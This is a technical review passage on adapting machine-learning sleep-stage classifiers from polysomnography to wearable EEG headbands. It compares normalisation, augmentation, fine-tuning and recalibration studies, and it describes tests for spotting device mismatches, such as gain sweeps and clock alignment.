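Hanna and Flöel (2023) describe the Greifswald program in *An accessible and versatile deep learning-based sleep stage classifier*. It filters each signal to 0.3–30 Hz and z-scores each channel over the whole recording. It doesn't remove artefacts first, so five bad minutes could shrink the EEG as in the example above. Hanna and Flöel also trained it on upside-down copies of the signals to imitate a change of reference, which scaling can't correct. A network trained this way should cope better with the ZMax's polarity, although they tested it only on PSG recordings.

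They also tested how much accuracy falls in live use, when the network can use only earlier epochs. Accuracy was about 2 percentage points lower at the start of the night and 1 point lower by the end. The real drop is probably larger. The paper describes z-scoring over each complete recording and no separate method for live use, so the test doesn't appear to include the errors from estimating the mean and standard deviation as the night goes on.

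### Does scaling help on another dataset?

In *Convolutional Monge Mapping Normalization for learning on sleep data*, Gnassounou, Flamary and Gramfort (2023) tested scaling by epoch and by night on three PSG collections, using 60 people from each. They trained a small network on one collection and tested it on another, or on different people from the same collection. They also tested spectrum matching, which gives each recording its own filter so that its average power at each frequency matches a reference spectrum from the training data. This method needs recordings from the new device but no sleep-stage labels for them.

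The table averages their results for balanced accuracy, which gives every stage equal weight.

| Method | Same collection (3 pairs) | Different collection (6 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 65.9% | 53.5% |
| Z-scoring by epoch | 68.5% | 53.6% |
| Z-scoring by night | 68.7% | 51.8% |
| Spectrum matching | 70.7% | 58.8% |

Scaling helped a little within a collection but gave no overall benefit between collections, where it would be most useful. The effect varied widely between pairs. Z-scoring by epoch raised accuracy from 48.7% to 57.0% for one pair and lowered it from 53.9% to 45.6% for another.

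Gain was evidently not the main difference between these collections. One used derivations from the side of the head and the other two used midline derivations, and the patients and scoring rules also differed. Spectrum matching did better, probably because it can correct differences at each frequency. Gnassounou and colleagues point out that a filter with a single coefficient does the same as ordinary scaling, so z-scoring is close to the simplest version of their method. Spectrum matching also shares a weakness with z-scoring each night separately, because a night with a lot of deep sleep has more slow-wave power, which the filter will reduce.

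Scaling by epoch loses amplitude, but on average it still did at least as well between collections as scaling by night. However, the paper reports accuracy over all the stages, which could hide the harm to N3, where losing amplitude would matter most.

The choice of method mattered less with far more training data. In *PSDNorm*, Gnassounou, Collas and colleagues (2025) trained U-Sleep's architecture on nine data collections and tested it on a tenth, repeating this so that each of the ten was tested once. The collections covered about 11,000 people in total. They changed only the normalisation in the first three layers. Balanced accuracy averaged 78.1% with batch normalisation, which uses stored statistics, 79.3% with layers that computed statistics from the recording itself, 79.5% with a layer that matches the spectrum inside the network, and 78.8% with spectrum matching before the network.

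These differences are small, and several are within the variation between training runs. The largest improvement from using the recording's own statistics was from 64.7% to 68.9%, on a collection of recordings from children whose average age was under 7. None of the ten collections came from a wearable, so the study doesn't show how the layers would handle a gain of 0.6.

### Random amplitudes in training

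Developers can also make a model less sensitive to gain by randomly scaling the training signals, which makes a fixed cut-off in microvolts less useful.

Bomatter and Gouk's 2025 test multiplied each channel by its own random factor, so signals from the left side could end up four times as large as those from the right. This may imitate differences in electrode contact, but it also teaches the model to ignore left-right asymmetry. *WaveMind* (2025) describes a version that uses one factor for all channels, which preserves the ratios between them. Its example varies the amplitude by only ±10%, which would do little to prepare a model for a device with a gain of 0.6.

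Bomatter and Gouk took their range of 0.5 to 2 from an earlier study in which four neurologists were asked which changes would not affect their reading of an EEG. Bomatter and Gouk found no consistent benefit, but they didn't test on a new device, so their result doesn't show whether the method protects a model against device shift.

In another part of the same experiment, scrambling the timing of the waves while keeping their power at each frequency lowered sleep-staging accuracy in two of the three networks. Those two seem to depend on the shape of the waves, which a change of gain does not alter.

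Random scaling adds nothing if the program normalises the signal afterwards, because normalisation cancels the random factor along with the device's gain. Random scaling could still be useful after normalisation, by preparing the model for errors in the scale caused by, for example, artefacts or an unusual mix of stages. However, the 0.37 in the artefact example would still be outside the range of 0.5 to 2.

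### When preprocessing looks like a better model

*iMINDBench* (2026) shows how much these choices can affect a comparison between models. It uses recordings from electrodes inside the brains of patients watching films, and scores models by AUROC on 15 tasks, such as detecting speech or the brightness of the picture.

The benchmark compared scaling each one-second window separately with scaling every window by statistics from the training data. Using the shared statistics was consistently better, by more than 0.10 in some settings, apparently because differences in signal amplitude between windows carried information. Those statistics usually came from an earlier or later part of the same patient's session, so the comparison resembles scaling by epoch versus scaling by night and isn't evidence for using one device's statistics on another.

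Leaving out a filter that removes activity below 0.5 Hz also lowered the average score of a network called HTNet, from 0.612 to 0.589. The best pretrained model that worked from the raw waveform scored 0.636, compared with 0.614 for HTNet. Leaving out the filter therefore lowered HTNet's score by about the size of the pretrained model's lead, and a poor choice of scaling could lower scores by several times more. *iMINDBench* concludes that one model's apparent advantage over another can depend strongly on normalisation and filtering.

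The best scope for normalisation depends on the task. In *Data Normalization Strategies for EEG Deep Learning*, Truong and Delorme (2025) predicted age and sex from the EEG of 2,836 people aged 5 to 21, and scaling each two-second window separately worked better. The average error for age fell from 3.3 years without scaling to 2.6, and accuracy for sex rose from 50% to 83%. Because 50% is no better than guessing, the network seems to have failed to learn without scaling, perhaps because training was short. The benefit might therefore be smaller with a better-tuned network.

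When researchers compare the sleep-staging models U-Sleep and YASA on the same nights of headband recordings, they are also comparing U-Sleep's robust scaling with YASA's features in microvolts. To find out which model is better, they would have to give each one a signal in the range it was designed for.

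## What can be done when normalising is not enough?

Normalisation corrects a constant gain and offset, but it does little about a different reference, a narrower filter or a noisier electrode. Some remedies for these problems need only an extra electrode or existing recordings, while others need many nights of recordings from the new device, with sleep stages labelled by an expert.

Labels are usually the most expensive part. *A Systematic Evaluation of Self-Supervised Learning for Label-Efficient Sleep Staging* (2025) explains that experts would need extensive retraining to score a wearable's EEG reliably on its own. Researchers therefore record PSG at the same time, score that, and copy the labels to the wearable's recording. Scoring one night can take up to two hours, so 100 nights could take 200 hours of expert work, on top of the PSG recordings.

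### Moving the reference electrode

The most direct remedy is to make the new device record the kind of signal the model was trained on. Salfi and colleagues adapted laboratory electrode cables to fit the ZMax's connectors so they could put its reference on the mastoid. They then ran four models trained on PSG. Kappa was 0.78 for YASA, 0.82 for U-Sleep, 0.82 for SleepTransformer and 0.83 for DeepResNet. Averaging the four models' probabilities for each stage gave 0.84.

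Salfi and colleagues' study has no scores for the usual reference, but results from other studies suggest that moving the reference could help a lot. Without adaptation, U-Sleep scored 0.57 on the ordinary ZMax in Jafarzadeh Esfahani and colleagues' study, and YASA scored 0.45 in Parry and Briganti's. Those scores are 0.25 and 0.33 lower than the mastoid results, while two studies of the same headband often differ by only 0.15 to 0.20. But Salfi and colleagues had the advantages of healthy volunteers with an average age of 26, electrodes placed by researchers, and a version of U-Sleep that had already been trained further on single EEG channels.

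YASA was not retrained in this way. Its kappa of 0.78 matches the figure that Salfi and colleagues quote from its original validation on a single PSG channel, which suggests that the headband's amplifier reduces accuracy only a little once the reference is right.

The combined models still underestimated deep sleep, at 99 minutes per night compared with the experts' 112. U-Sleep alone estimated 88 minutes. The models may also underestimate deep sleep on ordinary PSG, but Salfi and colleagues didn't run them on the PSG signals.

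Researchers could measure the benefit without a second headband by computing both derivations from the same PSG recording and running the same models on each.

The change does not help with existing recordings, and the wearer has to attach an electrode behind the ear. It could also break software, such as the live version of *ezscore-f*, that was trained on the ordinary ZMax's smaller, inverted waves.

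### Filtering the training data

If the hardware can't change, developers can alter the training data to resemble the new device's recordings. In *Sleep Staging for Wearable Electroencephalography Leveraging Machine Learning and Conventional Polysomnography Datasets*, Yilmaz, Martinez and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on polysomnography (PSG) and tested them on recordings from a headband called ULTEEMNite. Accuracy improved when they chose PSG derivations closer to the headband's electrodes, and when they filtered the training data to approximate the headband's spectrum. Information from neighbouring stretches of sleep also helped. The abstract doesn't give the size of any of these improvements.

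It makes sense to alter the training data rather than the headband's signal, because removing detail from a good recording is easier than restoring it to a poor one. Undoing the 18 Hz filter described earlier would mean multiplying the headband's signal at 25 Hz by about 2.2, which would also amplify its noise. Imitating the filter only requires multiplying the PSG signal at 25 Hz by 0.46.

Developers can design this filter even if the manufacturer doesn't publish its own filter settings, by comparing the average power at each frequency on the two devices. If the PSG recordings have four times the headband's power at 25 Hz, the filter should halve their amplitude there. This doesn't require any labels from the headband. However, as with scaling by device, if the two groups of people differ in age, the filter will also copy the effect of that difference on the signals.

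A model retrained on filtered data cannot use the frequencies that the headband loses. It should therefore do worse on PSG than a model trained on the full signal, so a laboratory that uses both devices may need two models.

### Correcting amplitudes and covariances

A device with several channels can change the relationships between them as well as their sizes. Suppose two channels each have a standard deviation of 10 µV, and the correlation between them is 0.8 in the training data but 0.2 on the target device. Neither channel's amplitude has changed, so correcting the gains does nothing. But the difference between the channels has a standard deviation of

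√(100 + 100 − 2 × 0.8 × 100) = 6.3 µV

in the training data and

√(100 + 100 − 2 × 0.2 × 100) = 12.6 µV

on the target device. A model that uses this difference will receive a value twice as large as it should be.

Covariance correction adjusts the sizes and the correlations together. It first transforms the training data so that the channels are uncorrelated and equally large, then gives them the sizes and correlations measured in a short calibration recording:

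corrected x = C_new^(1/2) × C_old^(−1/2) × (x − old mean) + new mean

C_old and C_new are the covariance matrices of the training and calibration data.

Won and Iwase (2026), in *Low-Density sEMG Four-Finger Recalibration with Limited Calibration Data*, compared amplitude and covariance correction on muscle signals. Three men wore an eight-channel armband while bending one finger at a time, and a classifier identified the finger. The men then took the armband off and put it back on. Because the armband was the same, the study tested changes in electrode position and skin contact, not in hardware.

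The classifier's features already cancelled any change in overall signal size, but the classifier still failed badly on some recordings because the relationships between the channels had changed. The table gives accuracy with a full calibration recording, and guessing would give about 25%.

| Method | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.9% | 24.5% | 73.7% |
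| One gain per channel | 95.6% | 37.6% | 85.8% |
| Separate gains for each finger | 95.5% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| Covariance correction for each finger | 98.5% | 98.7% | 95.0% |
| Both corrections for each finger | 98.9% | 99.0% | 96.7% |
| New classifier, calibration data only | 98.2% | 99.3% | 97.4% |

Using one gain per channel barely helped Participant 2. When an electrode moves along the arm, it may pick up more of the muscle that bends one finger and less of the muscle that bends another, and a single gain can't correct both. Allowing a different gain for each finger solved most of the problem. Covariance correction added several points for Participant 1 but little for the others.

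The figures for Participants 2 and 3 overstate the usual benefit because Won and Iwase, after seeing the results, selected only the pairs of wearings on which the original classifier did badly. On Participant 3's other pairs, applying both corrections lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 94.9%.

The old training data helped most when calibration data were scarce, which is a reason to keep them despite the result in the last row of the table. With one repetition per finger, the corrected old data gave accuracies of 97.5%, 98.4% and 95.0%, compared with 93.9%, 95.1% and 92.7% for a new classifier. Won and Iwase calculated that a recording that short would take 63 seconds, compared with 159 for the full one.

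Sleep staging has no equally easy calibration. Won and Iwase got their labels by telling people which finger to bend, and accelerometers can use gravity as a reference, but people can't enter N3 on request. A separate correction for each sleep stage would need at least one scored night. A single correction for all stages would need no labels, but it would treat any difference in the mix of stages as a difference between devices. Covariance correction also needs matching channels on both devices. With one EEG channel, the covariance matrix is a single number, so the correction reduces to a gain and an offset.

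### Fine-tuning on ear-EEG

The most informative comparison of retraining methods comes from ear-EEG. Lebiecka-Johansen, Strøm and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Different Strategies to Adapt Sleep Scoring Models from Scalp- to Ear-EEG*, started with a version of U-Sleep that reads one EEG channel. They tried three methods, separately and in every combination:

- They fine-tuned the model on PSG signals measured from one mastoid to the other, which resemble a signal measured from ear to ear. This used 7,570 existing recordings and none from the ear device.
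- They fine-tuned it on 100 nights of labelled ear-EEG.
- They ran the model on 5 or 12 ear-to-ear signals from the same night and averaged the resulting probabilities. This method, called ensemble prediction, involves no further training.

The first dataset had 20 young adults with four nights each, and the second had 10 with two nights each. To test the model on a person from either dataset, the researchers fine-tuned it on other people from both. The third dataset had one night each from 15 older and 7 younger people, and the researchers kept all of it out of fine-tuning. The table gives median kappas.

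| Adaptation | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Mastoid fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Ensemble | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Ear-EEG fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Mastoid fine-tuning and ensemble | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Mastoid and ear-EEG fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Ear-EEG fine-tuning and ensemble | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| All three | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

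At best, kappa rose from 0.71 to 0.83, from 0.67 to 0.77 and from 0.57 to 0.68. According to the abstract, all three improvements came from combinations of methods, but the 0.77 came from ear-EEG fine-tuning alone.

Without any ear-EEG labels, mastoid fine-tuning with ensemble prediction achieved about 70% of the best improvement in each dataset. A developer with no labelled nights from a new device could start with existing PSG recordings, provided they contain electrodes in similar positions. Once the model had trained on ear-EEG, mastoid fine-tuning made no measurable difference (an estimated change of −0.003).

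Ear-EEG fine-tuning by itself raised kappa by 0.11 and 0.10 in the first two datasets but only 0.07 in the third. Some of the gain in the first two may have come from learning the habits of those studies' scorers. The smaller gain in the third could also be due to its older participants, because the ear-EEG training nights came only from young adults.

In the first dataset, the ear electrodes and the PSG shared an amplifier, so the initial loss there can't be due to different electronics. Lebiecka-Johansen and colleagues say the adapted model performs comparably to scoring on scalp EEG, but they don't give the model's kappa on the simultaneous scalp recordings, so the remaining loss is unknown. They also left out 8 of the 122 nights and about 12% of the epoch labels because of poor signal.

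### When pretraining helps

Fine-tuning relies on what a model learned on the source device, but an older comparison shows that this may not be useful on the target. Waters and Clifford (2022), in *Comparison of deep transfer learning algorithms and transferability measures*, trained two networks on PSG and compared five methods of adapting them to 75 nights from 24 people wearing a Sleep Profiler headband. The simplest, head retraining, changes only the layers nearest the output. Another, CORAL, applies the same kind of covariance correction that Won and Iwase used, but to values inside the network.

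On a small network, CORAL with four layers retrained gave the best result, with a kappa of 0.718 and an accuracy of 80.0%. The same network trained only on the headband's recordings reached 77.0%. The 80.0% was the highest of many combinations of method and PSG collection, so the typical benefit was smaller. Retraining the whole network gave 77.3%, almost the same as training without the PSG data.

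A larger network, DeepSleepNet, reached 74.5% when trained from scratch, which beat every transfer method. Waters and Clifford suggest that retraining only the layers near the output couldn't undo everything the deeper network had learned from PSG. They still recommend head retraining when there is little time for testing, because it was the best or second-best transfer method in every condition. But only the comparison with networks trained from scratch showed that the transfer methods made DeepSleepNet worse.

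Pretraining can also help when the new signal is of a different kind. Coon, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Getting More from Less*, trained a network on 10,897 nights of EEG and eye signals, then fine-tuned it on pulse and breathing signals from about 1,400 people. On 161 other people, it identified sleep stages with 76.6% accuracy, compared with 67.6% for a network trained only on pulse and breathing. Learning the shapes of EEG waves doesn't help a network interpret a pulse, so the benefit probably came from learning the order and duration of sleep stages. The network reads about 50 minutes of sleep at a time, which is long enough to learn such patterns.

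Accuracy on deep sleep (N3) fell from 39.8% to 36.6%. The reported accuracy on N1 rose from 40.9% to 89.1%, which is hard to believe for a stage that models recognise poorly even with EEG, and may be an error. Coon and colleagues present the method as a way to improve consumer wearables, but their pulse and breathing signals came from a finger sensor and a breathing belt in PSG recordings. The training and test nights also came from the same study, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when the device changes.

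### A new sensor or new labels?

*Longitudinal cardiorespiratory wearable sleep staging in the home* uses a real wearable and compares the same model before and after retraining. Thirteen people with insomnia and depressive symptoms wore an adhesive chest patch for a total of 105 nights. The researchers used a wav2sleep model trained on heart and breathing signals from more than 10,000 PSG recordings. The patch has no breathing belt, so they calculated a breathing signal from the chest movements its accelerometer recorded.

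Without adaptation, the model reached a kappa of 0.554 on four sleep stages, with N1 and N2 combined as light sleep. After fine-tuning on other participants, it reached 0.679. Accuracy also varied less between people, with its standard deviation falling from 11.3 to 5.9 percentage points.

Most of the improvement was in deep sleep. The share of N3 epochs that the model recognised rose from 40% to 75%, while its accuracy on light sleep fell. Much of this change may come from how the nights were scored rather than from the patch. The expert had scored them from a single forehead electrode referenced to the mastoid. Slow waves are larger at the forehead than at the central sites used for the model's original labels, so more of them passed the 75 µV threshold, and N3 made up 36% of the scored epochs. The model learned to label more sleep as N3 when it was fine-tuned on these scores.

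The results without the breathing signal support this explanation. With only the heart signal, which the patch and PSG both record directly, fine-tuning raised kappa from 0.542 to 0.655, nearly as large an increase as with both signals. Adapting to the substitute breathing signal therefore can't account for much of the improvement. Fine-tuning improved agreement with the new labels, but those labels may overstate N3 compared with standard PSG scoring.

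### Updating batch normalisation

Some methods need recordings from the target device but no labels. The simplest recalculates the means and standard deviations stored in the network's batch normalisation layers. *Multi-joint and multi-planar lower-limb moment prediction from four inertial measurement units*, which estimates forces in the leg from motion sensors, did this with ten seconds of walking from each new person and left all the trained weights unchanged.

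Recalculating the normalisation statistics inside the model on data from the target device can correct more than normalising the input does, because each layer has separate statistics for each of its internal signals, called features. For example, one feature might respond mostly to slow waves and another mostly to beta activity. If a filter on the target device halves the beta activity, the beta feature will be about half its usual size, and the new statistics would enlarge it without changing the slow-wave feature. The correction works best when a feature responds to a narrow range of frequencies. It also enlarges any noise in the feature.

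*Unsupervised domain transfer* (Ahangarkiasari, Damgaard and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study by Fan and colleagues used batch normalisation statistics to improve sleep staging on new datasets. Those datasets contained only clean recordings, so the study is little help in predicting results on a noisy headband.

The new statistics depend on the mix of sleep stages in the recording, as they do when a program normalises each night. Estimating them from very small samples is worse. *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) warns that using one incoming example at a time can ruin the layer. Using a whole night is safer, but a live program needs a running estimate, which has the same trade-off between speed and stability as live normalisation.

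*StableSleep* (2025) goes further by adjusting each layer's learned scale and offset (γ and β) during use. It changes them to reduce the entropy of the model's output, a measure of uncertainty:

entropy = −Σ p × log(p)

Lowering entropy makes a model more confident but not necessarily more accurate. In the worked example of N3 and N2, the model classified a deep-sleep wave as N2 with a probability of 0.82. Raising that probability to 0.95 would cut the entropy from 0.47 to 0.20 and make the error worse. To limit such damage, *StableSleep* skips an update when the average entropy is outside a set range and restores a saved version of the layers when the model drifts too far. Neither safeguard would necessarily detect a model that is consistently and confidently wrong.

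### Adversarial training

Ahangarkiasari and colleagues tested another method that needs no labels. It relies on the recognisable pattern of a real night of sleep, in which people are usually awake at the beginning and end, and the stages tend to last for certain periods and follow a certain order. A model that receives a distorted signal often predicts a sequence of stages that breaks this pattern. Human scorers told the researchers that they sometimes ignore a bad channel because using it would give a sequence that makes no sense.

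The method trains U-Sleep against a second network, the discriminator, which uses U-Sleep's stage probabilities to classify a recording as source or target. Training adjusts U-Sleep's early layers so that the discriminator misclassifies target recordings as source. A second term in the loss penalises changes in how these layers process clean source recordings, so that the model keeps its original ability.

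A model could fool the discriminator by producing the same plausible output for every night. The researchers checked for this by comparing the model's outputs on randomly paired recordings. The average kappa between pairs was about zero, so the model was still responding to the individual signals.

The method was tested by adding artificial faults to about 3,900 PSG recordings. The reference labels were the sleep stages U-Sleep assigned to the undamaged signals, not human labels. The table shows some of the results.

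| Simulated fault | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in place of the EEG channel | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Noise in place of the eye channel | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Amplifier spikes at 20 Hz | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Only 1–20 Hz kept | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Only 5–20 Hz kept | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Only 10–20 Hz kept | 0.27 | 0.42 |

Ahangarkiasari and colleagues report gains in kappa of between 0.03 and 0.29. The largest gain is doubtful, because the two averages in its row, the first in the table, differ by only 0.19. The smallest comes from the 1–20 Hz filter, the closest of the three to a real headband's. A device that recorded nothing below 5 Hz would miss slow waves, so nobody would choose it for sleep staging.

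Ordinary normalisation would also have handled the noise faults. The researchers scaled and clipped the clean signals, as U-Sleep normally requires, but didn't repeat these steps after adding the faults. Repeating them reduced the harm from noise, and adversarial training then gave no further benefit against it. They conclude that the noise's amplitude had been the main problem. Adversarial training still helped with the other faults.

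The method had no significant effect when the target was a real dataset from another study, the 120 recordings that Tabar and colleagues described in 2023. Ahangarkiasari and colleagues think the most likely reason is the small number of recordings, because in their simulations the method needed several thousand to produce a good improvement. The recordings probably come from the same ear-EEG study as Lebiecka-Johansen's second dataset, on which fine-tuning with labels raised kappa from 0.67 to 0.77. Training with labels also worked better in the simulations, where conventional training on the spikes and filtered signals outperformed adversarial training every time.

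### Recalibrating the probabilities

Probability recalibration leaves the model alone and corrects its output. For a choice between two stages, a common version multiplies the model's score (the log-odds) by one constant and adds another:

corrected score = a × score + b

Developers choose a and b to fit labelled epochs from the target device. In the worked example of N3 and N2, the model gave a 100 µV wave a score of −1.5 at a gain of 0.6, which is an N3 probability of 0.18. With enough labelled epochs, the best values would be a = 1.67 and b = 5, so the corrected score is

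1.67 × (−1.5) + 5 = 2.5

This is a probability of 0.92, the same as on the source device. The correction works for every other wave in the example because the score depends only on amplitude, and the gain changes amplitude linearly. A real network combines many features that a new device affects in different ways, so the recovery would be less complete.

Recalibration can also help with a missing accelerometer. In the wake and sleep example, setting a to 1 and b to 1.15 would cancel the effect of filling the empty channel with zeros, raising the probability of wakefulness from 0.32 back to 0.60. The evidence from real movements would still be missing.

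Recalibration is limited because it always gives two epochs with the same original score the same corrected score. Suppose a device clips large waves, and the model gives 100 epochs a 0.30 probability of deep sleep (N3) when 50 of them are N3. Recalibration would change the probability to 0.50, which is accurate for the group but doesn't help identify the 50 N3 epochs. As long as a is positive, recalibration also keeps the epochs in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. If a unit error makes the model give every epoch the same output, no choice of a and b can separate the stages.

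The labelled sample has to represent how people will use the device. For example, recordings cut short by a flat battery would make b too high for a full night.

With five sleep stages, recalibration needs one offset per stage, far fewer parameters than a network has weights. Recalibration alone might have produced part of the chest patch model's improvement, since a higher offset for N3 would also have made the model label more sleep as N3. The study compared fine-tuning only with the unadapted model, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement required retraining.

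### Costs and risks

| Remedy | What it requires | Reported benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the reference | An extra electrode and an adapted cable | Kappa of 0.84 on the ZMax; gain not measured | Software made for the usual reference may fail |
| Filter the training data | Labelled source recordings and unlabelled target recordings | Better accuracy on ULTEEMNite; size not given | The filter copies differences between people |
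| Correct amplitude and covariance | Matching channels and a short labelled calibration | 10 to 75 points of accuracy on the armband, mostly on selected failures | Small losses where the original model already worked |
| Fine-tune on similar PSG derivations | Labelled PSG with suitable electrodes | 0.03 to 0.05 in kappa on ear-EEG | The derivations may not be similar enough |
| Fine-tune on the target device | Labelled nights, with up to two hours of scoring each | 0.07 to 0.11 in kappa on ear-EEG | The model also learns the scorers' habits |
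| Update batch normalisation | Unlabelled recordings and a network with these layers | No figure for a sleep wearable | Short or unusual recordings distort the statistics |
| Adversarial training | Probably thousands of unlabelled recordings | 0.03 to 0.29 in kappa on simulated faults; nothing significant on a real dataset | Plausible nights that are wrong |
| Recalibrate probabilities | A small labelled sample | Complete in the worked example; untested in these studies | A sample with the wrong mix of stages biases the result |

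## How can a mismatch be found before it affects patients?

A remedy works only if it matches the fault, and a laboratory can find most faults with a series of tests. The first tests require only a file from the new device, while the last requires people to wear both devices on the same night.

### Checking the file

| Property | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Calculate the standard deviation of the sleep EEG, which should be tens of microvolts | A gain that is wrong by a factor of two or three |
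| Sampling rate | Divide the number of samples by the time between a known start and stop | A clock that is slightly fast or slow |
| Derivation and channel order | Ask the wearer to look left and right, then blink | The exact position of each electrode |
| Filters | Feed waves of known size and frequency into the device | Problems with skin contact |

Comparing a recording's apparent length with its true length can reveal a sampling-rate mismatch. Eight hours at 250 Hz produce 7,200,000 samples. If software assumes a rate of 256 Hz, the recording appears more than 11 minutes too short.

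The eye movements work as a test because looking left raises the voltage near the left eye and lowers it near the right. On a headband like the ZMax, the two channels therefore move in opposite directions. Swapping the channels reverses this pattern, but so does inverting both. Blinking distinguishes the two faults. It moves both channels in the same direction, so inverting them flips the blink signal, while swapping them leaves it almost unchanged.

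Testing the filters is safer than relying on published settings, which conflict for the Dreem headbands. *Multicenter evaluation of the Waveband system for automated sleep assessment* gives an upper limit of 18 Hz for the Waveband, first sold as the Dreem 3. The laboratory should also record the firmware version, because an update can change a filter without changing the product's name.

### Comparing amplitudes and spectra

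The next test compares the magnitudes of the new device's samples with those in the training data. Percentiles are more informative than an average because different faults affect different parts of the range. The figures in this table are invented.

| Percentile of signal size | Training data | Gain of 0.6 | Clipping at 50 µV | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 10 µV | 6 µV | 10 µV | 14 µV |
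| 95th | 40 µV | 24 µV | 40 µV | 41 µV |
| 99th | 80 µV | 48 µV | 50 µV | 81 µV |

A lower gain reduces every percentile by the same factor. Clipping affects only the largest values, while noise mainly raises the smallest.

Percentiles can't distinguish a lower gain from a new reference that shrinks the signal by a similar amount. Power spectra can help, because a new reference usually changes the shape of the spectrum and a lower gain doesn't. They also reveal filters and mains hum. But they contain no information about polarity and can't separate sweat artefacts from slow waves of the same frequency.

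Both comparisons also pick up differences between the two groups of wearers, such as age. Matching the groups by age reduces this problem, and recording the same people on both devices removes it.

### The gain sweep

Those comparisons show how the signals differ, but not whether the difference affects the model's predictions. To test the model's sensitivity to amplitude, a developer can multiply recordings from the source device by gains from 0.25 to 4 and run the model on each version. The developer can then plot the minutes of each predicted sleep stage against the gain to see where the predictions change, without needing any sleep-stage labels.

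The table shows the sweep applied to the earlier worked example, in which a model uses a 75 µV cut-off to separate equal numbers of N2 and N3 epochs.

| Gain | Epochs labelled N3 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% |
| 0.5 | Under 1% |
| 0.8 | 28% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 68% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 4 | 98% |

A 20% loss of amplitude removes nearly half of the deep sleep (N3) this model predicts. A model that rescaled each night's signal would label the same share N3 at every gain. If the percentile comparison had found a gain of 0.6 on the new device, running the sweep at 0.6 would predict the near-total loss of N3 in the earlier example.

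The developer should apply the gain to the raw signal, before any filtering or normalisation, because a real device would change the signal at that point. Plotting how many epochs change stage at each gain is also useful, since changes in opposite directions can leave the total for each stage the same. The plot should include how many epochs the program rejects as artefacts at each gain.

Scaling one channel at a time imitates poor contact on one side, and multiplying the signal by −1 tests the effect of polarity. If performance stays constant across the sweep, the model can handle changes in signal size, but it could still fail because of a different filter, reference or noise level.

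### Removing each sensor in turn

To test how a missing sensor would affect the model, the developer runs it on labelled recordings from the original device, first with every signal present and then with one signal removed at a time. The developer should fill each gap exactly as the software will on the new device, because the filling method can change the result.

The Waveband's software, for example, filters the accelerometer data to 0.1–0.5 Hz to pick up movements that resemble breathing. Zeros in that channel would mean that the head never moves with the breath, which may be rare in the training data.

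This test can't detect a sensor that works but produces an unfamiliar signal. In Wang and colleagues' study, adding an unfamiliar pulse signal gave much worse results than using EEG alone. A developer can check for this problem by removing signals one at a time from labelled recordings made on the target device. If accuracy improves when a working sensor's signal is removed, the model is probably misreading that signal.

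### Two devices and two clocks

Recording the same people with both devices on the same nights shows how well the model agrees with experts on each device (the source and transfer scores). The difference between the two scores is the total loss of accuracy. It doesn't identify the cause, so the earlier tests are still useful. The result also applies only to people like those recorded, and wearing two devices at once can disturb the fit of both.

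The comparison depends on matching the two clocks. Suppose a night has 960 epochs and 150 changes of stage. If a perfect scorer's labels are one epoch late, they will be wrong at all 150 changes, and agreement will fall from 100% to 84%, but the total minutes in each stage will hardly change. Low agreement despite accurate totals therefore suggests a timing problem, since a gain error usually changes the totals too.

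Two recordings started together can still be misaligned, because devices take different times to start up and their clocks run at slightly different speeds. A clock that is fast by 50 parts per million gains 1.4 seconds in eight hours. Dropped samples can cause much larger timing errors.

*EEG data alignment across devices using a neural network* (Olsen, Damgaard and colleagues, Aarhus University, 2025) describes a network trained to find the time offset between wearable EEG and PSG. The network takes 15 minutes of signal from each device and estimates the probability that the two signals are aligned. The training data came from 80 nights on which the ear and PSG electrodes shared one system, so the correct alignment was known. The researchers created misaligned examples by shifting one signal by 10 to 300 seconds. To align a new recording, the program tries 2,500 offsets across a 20-minute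 window, then searches progressively smaller windows around the best estimate.

The hardest test used electrodes around the ear and a separate PSG system, and the correct offset between the two was unknown. The network's alignment was within five seconds of an earlier manual one on 12 of 17 recordings. Olsen and colleagues judged the network's alignment more convincing on four of the other five, but accepted that it was wrong by 23 seconds on the last. An error of that size would put most of each epoch's signal under a neighbouring epoch's label.

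The network outperformed a simpler method that lines up large artefacts, but it doesn't flag uncertain results. It also finds only one offset per recording, so it can't correct for clock drift or dropped samples.

In the Waveband study, participants blinked five times at one-second intervals, and the researchers used the blinks to verify an automatic alignment. Repeating the blinks in the morning would reveal any drift that had built up overnight.

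### How a good average hid 26 minutes of deep sleep

The Waveband's maker, Beacon Biosignals, tested the headband and its scoring algorithm on people with insomnia symptoms. The final analysis included 38 nights with simultaneous PSG. The main reference was the majority vote of three technologists, and the algorithm's scoring matched it on 85.6% of epochs. The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval was 83.9%, above the study's target of 80%.

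After sending the results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the researchers had three more technologists score the nights. They then compared the headband and each technologist with the consensus of the other five. Average agreement was 87.3% for the headband and 85.9% for the technologists. This analysis was unplanned, but it made the comparison with human scorers fairer because no technologist helped set the standard they were judged against.

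The average minutes per night show a problem that these percentages don't.

| Measure | PSG, three-scorer consensus | Waveband |
|---|---|---|
| Total sleep | 391.2 | 392.3 |
| N1 | 34.0 | 27.6 |
| N2 | 230.7 | 207.6 |
| N3 | 51.6 | 77.8 |
| REM | 74.9 | 79.3 |

The headband overestimated time in N3 by 26 minutes, or about 50%. It correctly identified 97.8% of N3 epochs but also labelled 11.7% of N2 epochs as N3. Because N2 was by far the most common stage, those errors added about 2,050 false N3 epochs, more than half the number of real ones. But the false epochs were only 5.6% of all epochs, so they had little effect on overall agreement.

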